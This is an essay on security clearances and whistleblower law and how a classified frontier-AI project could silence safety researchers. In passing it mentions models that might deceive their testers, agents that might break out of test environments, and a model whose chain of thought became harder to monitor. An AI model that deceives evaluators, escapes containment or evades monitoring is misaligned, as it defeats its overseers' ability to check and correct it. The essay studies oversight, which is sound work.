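A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but they also need a reason to see each one. The person who holds the information decides whether the requester has a "need to know", and must challenge requests that seem unfounded. Agencies keep the most sensitive material in compartments or special access programmes, whose members can discuss it only with one another. The head of the agency that creates a special access programme sets the procedure for admitting people.

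Suppose a model does well on a test of whether it deceives its operators. The result means little if the model saw similar tests in training, but the people who know what was in the training data work in another compartment. A researcher who doubts the result can ask them, but they must refuse unless her own job requires the answer. If she keeps asking, she may start to look like a security problem, because under Clinton's order, staff are encouraged and expected to report anything that casts doubt on a colleague's eligibility. Her managers could also dismiss her objection by truthfully saying that she hadn't seen all the evidence.

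Part of one AI company's safety testing already works this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has tested whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic said in 2025 that the agency had given it a list of warning signs at a classification level Anthropic's technical staff could see. The staff could use the list without being able to check the secret information behind it.

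Compartments also limit whom a dissenter can ask for advice. She cannot discuss compartmented work with a friend who has the same level of clearance in another agency, or with a lawyer who has no clearance. Two researchers in different compartments might each hold half of the evidence that a system was unsafe and be unable to tell each other. That would make it harder for them to threaten to leave together, which in the bargaining example was the only way a researcher the leadership could do without might still win. Within a compartment, however, a few people who see each other daily could talk freely and might organise quite easily.

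### Why courts rarely examine clearance decisions

In November 1981 Thomas Egan, who was neither a spy nor a dissenter, got a job as a labourer at a naval base in Washington state that serviced Trident submarines. The job was conditional on satisfactory security and medical reports, according to the Federal Circuit's *Thomas E. Egan, Petitioner, v. Department of the Navy, Respondent* (1986). Quimbee's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* explains that the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problems, which he had disclosed himself. He lost the job because it required a clearance.

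Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. Its presiding official reviewed the reasons for refusing the clearance and sided with him. The full board ruled that it had no power to review those reasons, but a federal appeals court disagreed. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three for the Navy.

Justice Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, accepted that courts generally presume a right to review. But he wrote, as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security". Officials granting a clearance have to predict whether someone might one day compromise a secret, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to second-guess them. The standards were also incompatible, because the board upheld a dismissal for misconduct only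 if most of the evidence supported it, while a clearance official had to refuse a clearance if there was any doubt. Congress could have told the board to examine clearance decisions anyway, but had not clearly done so.

The board can still review whether the job needed a clearance, whether the agency really refused or revoked it, and whether it followed the required procedure. That review doesn't help a researcher whose complaint is that the agency's reason was false. A government employer would have to show that she probably leaked in order to dismiss her for it, but it can revoke her clearance if it isn't sure she won't leak.

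Other courts have applied *Egan* broadly. Nathan Mowery claimed religious discrimination and retaliation when the CIA stopped processing him for a post after a psychological evaluation. The CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, but in 2022 an appeals court still refused to examine the decision because it rested on a judgement about whether he could be trusted. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another appeals court rejected a claim that officials had stalled a man's clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination.

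The most important extension of *Egan* for a dissenter is *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The FBI had withdrawn a man's clearance and dismissed him, and he sued partly on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, the judges held unanimously that *Egan* barred his constitutional claims too.

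Courts will hear a claim if they can settle it without reassessing the security judgement. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit allowed an FBI employee to argue that colleagues had discriminated against him by making security reports they knew to be false. A researcher might therefore have a case if her manager invented an accusation, but probably not if the manager sincerely thought that her persistence made her untrustworthy.

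### The ban on reprisals

The main protection against such treatment is section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which bars officials from withholding, suspending or revoking a clearance, or threatening to do so, in retaliation for certain lawful disclosures. It covers contractors' employees as well as government staff. An earlier presidential directive, PPD-19 of 2012, has a similar ban, under which complaints go to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog (*Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*).

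The statute fits a safety researcher's situation surprisingly well. It protects a report to her own supervisor, even if the report is oral and reporting problems is part of her normal duties. She must reasonably believe she is reporting a breach of the law, mismanagement, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. A researcher who says that a system will help people make a weapon is describing a specific danger, but one who says that the tests are too weak to show whether the system is safe may not be, although she could perhaps call the weak testing mismanagement.

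A researcher who loses her clearance after making a disclosure has 90 days to appeal within the agency. An inspector general is supposed to establish the facts within 180 days but can take longer. If her disclosure contributed to the decision, she wins unless the agency shows that it would probably have made the same decision without it. But whoever decides the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat to national security. If she wins, the agency must return her as nearly as it can to her old position, and may add back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. For a researcher earning $1 million a year, the maximum damages are less than four months' pay.

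If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the director of national intelligence, and the statute gives her no right to go to court afterwards. Jay Clayton, the current director, also heads the Super Intelligence Force. If the force came to oversee a sole project, he would be responsible for the project and would also hear appeals from the people it had excluded.

The law also allows no appeal against an investigative suspension of a year or less, and an agency head can certify that a longer one is needed. If a year's suspension ended in revocation, and everyone then used the full 90, 180 and 60 days, 695 days would pass before the director received the dissenter's appeal, not counting the time the agency head took to decide. Leading AI companies now release new models every few months, so she could win long after the system she had warned about was in use.

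Complainants seem to win very rarely, but the published evidence is thin. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unfinished review by staff of the intelligence community's inspector general, who found that six agencies had upheld one of 190 reprisal complaints, after 742 days. Some of the other complaints were presumably unfounded, and the law has become stronger since. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that six intelligence inspectors general had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in two years and opened 960 investigations. Closed cases took between 113 and 410 days on average, depending on the office. Neither set of figures separates out complaints about clearances, so we can't tell from them how a researcher with a good case would do.

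Much also depends on how independent the inspectors general are. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The list also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer whose clients include whistleblowers in classified cases. He had represented the intelligence official whose disclosures led to Trump's first impeachment, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Lawyers like Zaid are among the few people outside government a cleared dissenter can talk to about her case in any detail, so revoking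 his clearance could affect his clients too.

Zaid sued, and Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* quotes his lawyer as saying that Zaid had received no notice, no investigation and no chance to appeal. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation. He relied on a 1993 D.C. Circuit ruling that the government's wide discretion over clearances earns it "judicial deference, not immunity from judicial review" of constitutional claims. The government appealed in January (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore, 2025, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*).

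Trump also suspended clearances at four law firms because of their clients and the lawyers they had hired. The suspensions covered all of a firm's employees, according to The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, an article by a former security official. Judges quickly blocked most of the sanctions, but *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* notes that the first emergency orders for three of the firms left the clearance suspensions in place. All four firms later won their cases. CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals and changed its mind a day later.

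One panel of the D.C. Circuit heard the firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May. The government's lawyer told it that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had acted because of someone's race or religion, or because the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek (2026), *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). He suggested impeachment, elections or new legislation as remedies (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). On 19 November the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, still spoke of the panel's decision as pending and thought the government might take the case to the Supreme Court (Simson (2026), *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

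A victory for Zaid might not help an AI researcher much. His lawyer argued that the courts could step in because the president had made the decision himself and the agencies had skipped their usual procedure. Officials who wanted to remove a researcher could follow that procedure. Zaid could point to a presidential order that named him, while a researcher would have to prove a hidden motive from a file she might not be allowed to read.

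People outside government can lose a clearance with little explanation. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, told a newspaper that he was surprised to see a hastily converted presidential aircraft in use abroad. In August 2026 the Pentagon accused him of leaking secrets about the plane and revoked his clearance. *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (Albert L, 2026) reports that he learned of the revocation from a post on X and said nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed. He told the Associated Press that he would sue. The Pentagon may have evidence that it has not published, but the case could still make other clearance holders more wary of talking to journalists.

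The dispute closest to AI safety concerned a company, and no clearance was at stake. The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk over the limits it set on military use. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the opinion in *Lee v. Garland*, accepted for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. A government that sees a company's safety limits as a security risk could take the same view of an employee who argued for such limits, and *Egan* would make that judgment harder to challenge.

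### Britain's way of hearing appeals

British vetting resembles the American system in many ways. An employer has to sponsor the applicant, and officials decide how far to trust her. Existing staff and contractors who lose their clearance can appeal within the department and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. The panel can only make a recommendation, and the head of the department decides.

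Britain and the United States differ more in what a tribunal may hear. Kashif Tariq, a British immigration officer, lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He claimed race and religious discrimination. In 2011 Britain's Supreme Court allowed an employment tribunal to hear the case partly in secret, with a security-cleared advocate representing his interests in the closed sessions. Tariq could not see the secret evidence, a serious disadvantage because the advocate could not ask him to explain it, but a judge could still examine it. An American court hearing a similar claim would probably decline to consider whether the government had been right to distrust the employee.

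A sole project would need a procedure of this kind more than most employers do, because a mistaken revocation would cost its staff more.

### Clearances without a second employer

About four million Americans were eligible to see classified information in 2019, and thousands of agencies and contractors employed them. Agencies must generally accept one another's clearances, so a cleared engineer who falls out with one defence contractor can take her clearance to another. Someone who leaves government service can usually regain access within two years without a full investigation. Agencies must also check a shared database for past revocations, so having a clearance revoked affects later applications for cleared work in a way that resigning need not.

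A sole project would make the clearance much less portable for anyone who wanted to stay in frontier AI. The table compares the two cases, and its last column is inference.

| Event | Cleared worker with many possible employers | Researcher in a cleared sole project |
|---|---|---|
| She resigns | Another contractor can sponsor her | She can use the clearance only outside frontier development |
| Managers end her access | She can look for a contractor that needs her | She stays, cut off from the evidence, or leaves the field |
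| Officials suspend her clearance | Her employer may move or dismiss her | The same, and the system may be in use before they decide |
| Officials revoke her clearance | She can often do similar work that is not secret | She can work only on open or older models |

In the bargaining example, a researcher who would lose 9 by leaving kept quiet because her threat to leave was not credible. Losing her clearance would usually leave her worse off than resigning, since it would also rule out cleared jobs at a government testing body or on a congressional committee's staff, where her knowledge would be especially useful. A few revocations would be enough to frighten her colleagues, and officials might not even intend that effect. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and in a cleared project a similar accusation could end a career whether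 or not it was related to dissent. In 1954 the government withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that covered his opinions on weapons policy as well as his associations.

If a contractor ran the project, its managers would at least have to persuade government officials to revoke a dissenter's clearance, and those officials might recognize that the managers were acting on a grudge. A state-run project would lack that separation unless a different agency decided on clearances.

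### What clearances protect

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the model without paying to train it, and could strip out its safeguards. Foreign governments have good reason to try, and recruiting an employee may be the easiest way. Vetting can identify people with large debts or suspicious foreign ties before they get access to the weights, and compartments limit how much any one person can take. Both measures improve safety, because even the most careful project can't control a stolen model. But vetting isn't reliable. Aldrich Ames held a clearance while he sold the CIA's secrets to Moscow, and Edward Snowden held one when he copied files from the National Security Agency.

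Clearances can also help dissenters. A researcher in a classified project could not publish her evidence, but she could lawfully show the actual test results to an inspector general and, under the proper procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. These officials can summon her managers and compare their account with hers. The project would find it harder to mislead a cleared official who checked the details than a journalist with an anonymous source.

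A dissenter's appeal to overseers can work only if they can see the same material she does. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do, and few members could judge a disputed test result without expert staff. If the project's leaders controlled access to its compartments, they could keep out the people best able to understand her concerns.

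## What could a researcher lawfully disclose, and to whom?

A researcher with a security clearance can lawfully report a danger to a short list of officials, with some legal protection. A researcher at an ordinary private company has signed a contract that usually forbids disclosing confidential information. The law overrides that contract only for disclosures to certain people about certain subjects, mostly lawbreaking. These exceptions may not cover a researcher who objects to a premature safety declaration, because it is often legal to release a system with little evidence that it is safe.

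### Contracts in a private company

In a private company, a researcher's duty not to disclose information comes from a confidentiality agreement, which covers things like a model's design and test results. A non-disparagement agreement forbids staff from criticising the company, even by repeating well-known facts. Most private employers in the United States use such agreements, according to Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*.

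Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to make both promises for life and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Under terms like these, leaving publicly costs far more than leaving silently, so people who object to a system are likely to leave without saying why.

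After the terms became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic admitted that summer that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them. Both companies kept their confidentiality terms, so a former OpenAI employee released from the promise can call the company reckless but still can't publish the confidential test results that convinced her.

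In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but wanted employees to be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation if every other process failed.

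The letter contained very little detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories' contracts might explain the lack of detail, as Platformer pointed out. But a group with nothing specific to report would have written much the same letter, so readers could not tell whether the signatories were holding anything back.

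### Reporting to the government

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from trade secret liability when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but not reports of something dangerous but legal. It also does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract or stop the company from firing the person who made the report.

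Securities law offers another route, because federal rules forbid companies to hinder anyone from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. A researcher could use this route to report possible fraud if her company had told investors that a system was safe while knowing of evidence that it was not. The route would not apply to a state-run project, which would have no investors to mislead.

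Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised beforehand that the company's agents might break out of their test environment and had warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and laws for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, although New York's is an exception.

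### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. Its main clause, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or preventing such disclosures by contract. The employee can disclose to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

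An unsafe but legal decision can therefore qualify, but only if the danger is on a very large scale. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. As with reports by clearance holders, a researcher's report may not describe a specific danger if the researcher doubts only the tests.

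She could instead argue that the declaration broke the law, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would protect managers who sincerely misread the evidence if their reading was reasonable, and the researcher and her managers disagree about whether it was.

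The same analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from the protections. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report violations of the law, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how far that definition extends, and an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger may fall outside it. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

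Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee each month on its investigation. The company must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any the employee has accused. A privately owned sole project would have to do the same. A state-run project might not, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

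### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, wherever the company is based. Declaring a model safe without proper testing could breach that duty even if it broke no American law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. A "breach" includes conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.

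European whistleblowers can also go public without losing their protection if they have told the authorities and nobody takes appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. That would cover a newspaper interview, which SB 53 does not.

The directive takes effect through member states' laws, so a European court probably could not protect the job of a researcher in San Francisco, though she could send a report to the EU's AI Office. The directive does not override national rules on classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. Staff on a classified European project might therefore have no protection under either law.

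### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would protect disclosures throughout the United States about decisions that are unsafe but legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending in early November 2026, after Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. S. 1792 will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

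The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no threshold of 50 casualties. Current and former employees and contractors could report violations to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers, and would need only a reasonable belief that they were right. No contract could take these rights away. The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

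The bill would also help complainants prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Retaliation is very hard to prove in a case like this. The bill borrows its rules of proof from a law that protects airline workers. A complainant would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

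If she won, she would get her job back and double her lost pay. A researcher earning $1 million a year who had been out of work for 18 months would receive $3 million plus interest, ten times the maximum compensatory damages for a reprisal against a clearance holder.

But the bill might not apply to a government-run project. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays for work, and American courts normally assume that "person" does not include the federal government.

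### Speaking out from a classified project

The American government can classify only information that it owns, controls or pays someone to produce. If the sole project were private and did no government work, a researcher who revealed its trade secrets would mainly risk a lawsuit, but in a classified project she could go to prison. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. An executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but a researcher who thinks they have done so must challenge the classification through official channels.

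People with access to the most sensitive information also make a lifelong promise to submit their writing to the government before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over all his profits because he had broken his promise.

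Five former officials later challenged the review systems of the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence's office. They argued that the rules were vague, reviews took too long and officials could use them to suppress criticism. A federal appeals court upheld the systems in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), relying largely on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

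Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, so a former researcher in a sole project could still publish her opinions. She would probably lose the details that made them persuasive and some control over when they appeared. Jacob Coxon's posts about Anthropic prompted colleagues to speak up almost immediately. If he had needed approval, the posts might have appeared weeks later, after a new system was in use.

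The disclosures staff could lawfully make would depend heavily on which part of the government ran the project. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. They can tell the press if no statute forbids the disclosure and the information is not classified. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights to save money. His agency fired him for revealing sensitive information, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that his disclosure could be protected because only the agency's own regulations forbade it. Staff of a government-run project that marked its test results "sensitive" without classifying them might be freer to warn the public than OpenAI's employees are now.

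The act excludes the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. The president can also exclude any agency or unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The law that protects contractors' employees has a similar exclusion. A sole project inside the Department of Energy would probably be covered, but one inside the NSA would not. A separate law bans reprisals against intelligence staff and contractors, but Congress left its enforcement to the president, and they cannot sue under it.

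A 1998 law gives intelligence staff and contractors the main route for taking a classified warning to Congress. An employee brings an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees, so a warning could reach them within three weeks, soon enough to affect a pending release. If either official fails to act, the employee can approach the committees directly, after telling the agency and following its security instructions.

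But an urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity, and the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Managers could describe almost any argument over a safety declaration as a difference of opinion, so the researcher would do better to report a definite failing, such as a test that staff had skipped. Even a well-founded complaint can be delayed. In 2019, an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks because the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern.

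Members of Congress who receive a warning can question the project's leaders in private or cut its funding. They can't be prosecuted for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, but few members have done anything similar since.

| Rule | Who it protects | Whom they can tell | Is an unsafe but legal decision enough? |
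|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret immunity | Anyone holding the secret | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | No |
| SB 53 | Some safety staff; all employees for breaches of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Only if it creates a specific danger of catastrophe |
| EU directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and former staff | Company, authorities and sometimes the public | Only if it breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
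| S. 1792 (not law) | Current and former staff and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Staff of most federal agencies | Anyone, but only certain officials and Congress if classified | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Intelligence staff rules | Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies | Managers, inspectors general, intelligence committees | Yes on paper, but without a right to sue |

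### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working on a problem. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, they were worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

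Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel at OpenAI, and by August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation.

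On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI's security staff, looking for the source, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on the Signal app. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

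OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" but did not elaborate. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

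The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says it cited how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the only reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and reported her mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

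Neither account has been proved. Korbak and Balesni don't dispute using Signal, so they may well have broken a rule. Korbak also calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and if he is right, a company that wanted to remove a critic could find the same fault with many employees. Zvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI, acknowledges that it may have evidence it can't publish for legal reasons. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, so remaining staff cannot rely on OpenAI's reassurance. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns.

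The existing laws fit their case badly. SB 53 would protect the concerns they raised with managers, if those concerns were about a specific danger of catastrophe. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would protect their messages to Greenblatt or METR. A court would have to separate the protected objections from the unprotected conversations, even though both were about the same danger.

After their dismissal, the three could still speak publicly. They gave interviews, answered OpenAI's account on X and published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to tell staff clearly how they could work with outside groups. A research leader at OpenAI said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Outsiders could also check part of what the three said, because in its published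 report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought.

In a classified sole project, the FBI might have investigated the Signal messages as a possible crime. The researchers would have had to submit their letter and posts for review, and reviewers could have removed the claim that the models were becoming harder to monitor. The report on Astra might also have been secret. The researchers could still have gone to an inspector general or, through the proper channels, to Congress, but they could not have shown the public that the company's explanations were inconsistent. OpenAI could not have used classified evidence to defend itself in public.

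### When employees are free to talk

The best evidence of how much nondisclosure agreements hide comes from ordinary workplaces. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that, from 2019, stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. It estimates how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, changed once the laws took effect.

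The laws lowered firms' average ratings by about 5 per cent. A firm rated 3.5 out of 5 would lose less than a fifth of a point. Workers wrote more negative reviews and made more complaints to federal agencies. Those who wrote negative reviews also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests they feared retaliation less.

These laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the agreements may not account for the whole effect. The study concerned unlawful treatment of workers, which they can recognise more easily than a badly designed safety test. An AI researcher's review would also be easier to trace to her, because few people would know what she knew.

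In the published version of the study, Sockin and colleagues add the argument that silencing workers also harms rival employers, because good firms can't stand out when workers can't criticise bad ones. Among competing AI companies, a careful developer would gain if staff at a careless one could speak freely. A sole project would have no rival to be compared with, so its leaders would have one less reason to allow criticism.

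Other research suggests that letting employees speak more freely affects a firm's conduct as well as its reputation. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened nondisclosure agreements, the press published more news about the affected firms, and that news was more negative and moved share prices more. The increase was concentrated in firms that had many employees and already received a lot of press attention. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after similar measures. If that result holds up, employers fix some problems because workers can talk about them.

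### What silence tells outsiders

A regulator who hears no complaints from an AI project has to decide how to interpret the silence. In a hypothetical case, he at first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new system is unsafe. Researchers can move to other employers and explain why they left. The chance that someone will leave publicly is 80 per cent if the system is unsafe and 10 per cent if it is safe, since someone might still leave because of a mistake or a quarrel.

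Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would be unsafe and 700 safe. Nobody would speak out about 60 of the unsafe ones and 630 of the safe ones. If the regulator hears nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe is 60 out of 690, or about 9 per cent, so the silence is reassuring.

Now suppose that a sole project leaves researchers with nowhere else to go, and the chance that someone leaves publicly falls to 10 per cent if the system is unsafe and 5 per cent if it is safe. Nobody then speaks out about 270 of the 300 unsafe systems and 665 of the 700 safe ones, so a system that nobody has spoken out about has a 270 in 935 chance of being unsafe, or about 29 per cent. The chance was 30 per cent to begin with, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the silence.

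| Out of 1,000 systems | Someone leaves publicly | Nobody does | Chance that a system is unsafe if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exit | 240 unsafe, 70 safe | 60 unsafe, 630 safe | 9 per cent |
| Closed exit | 30 unsafe, 35 safe | 270 unsafe, 665 safe | 29 per cent |

In this example, he would also learn less from a public resignation if exit were closed. A resignation would raise his estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe to 77 per cent with an open exit, but only to 46 per cent with a closed one, because people would then leave an unsafe project only twice as often as a safe one. Different assumptions could easily reverse this. If the penalties for leaving were so severe that only, say, 0.5 per cent of people left a safe project, a resignation would raise his estimate to about 90 per cent. Silence would still leave it at 28 per cent, because almost everyone would stay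 quiet about an unsafe system too.

Public resignations, or their absence, may be less informative in today's industry than in the open-exit example, because people resign over the industry's general direction as well as over particular systems. If there were a 60 per cent chance of a public resignation even when a system was safe, silence would lower the regulator's estimate only to about 18 per cent. Nondisclosure duties weaken the signal further, because it is hard to distinguish a researcher who cannot describe the evidence from one who has none.

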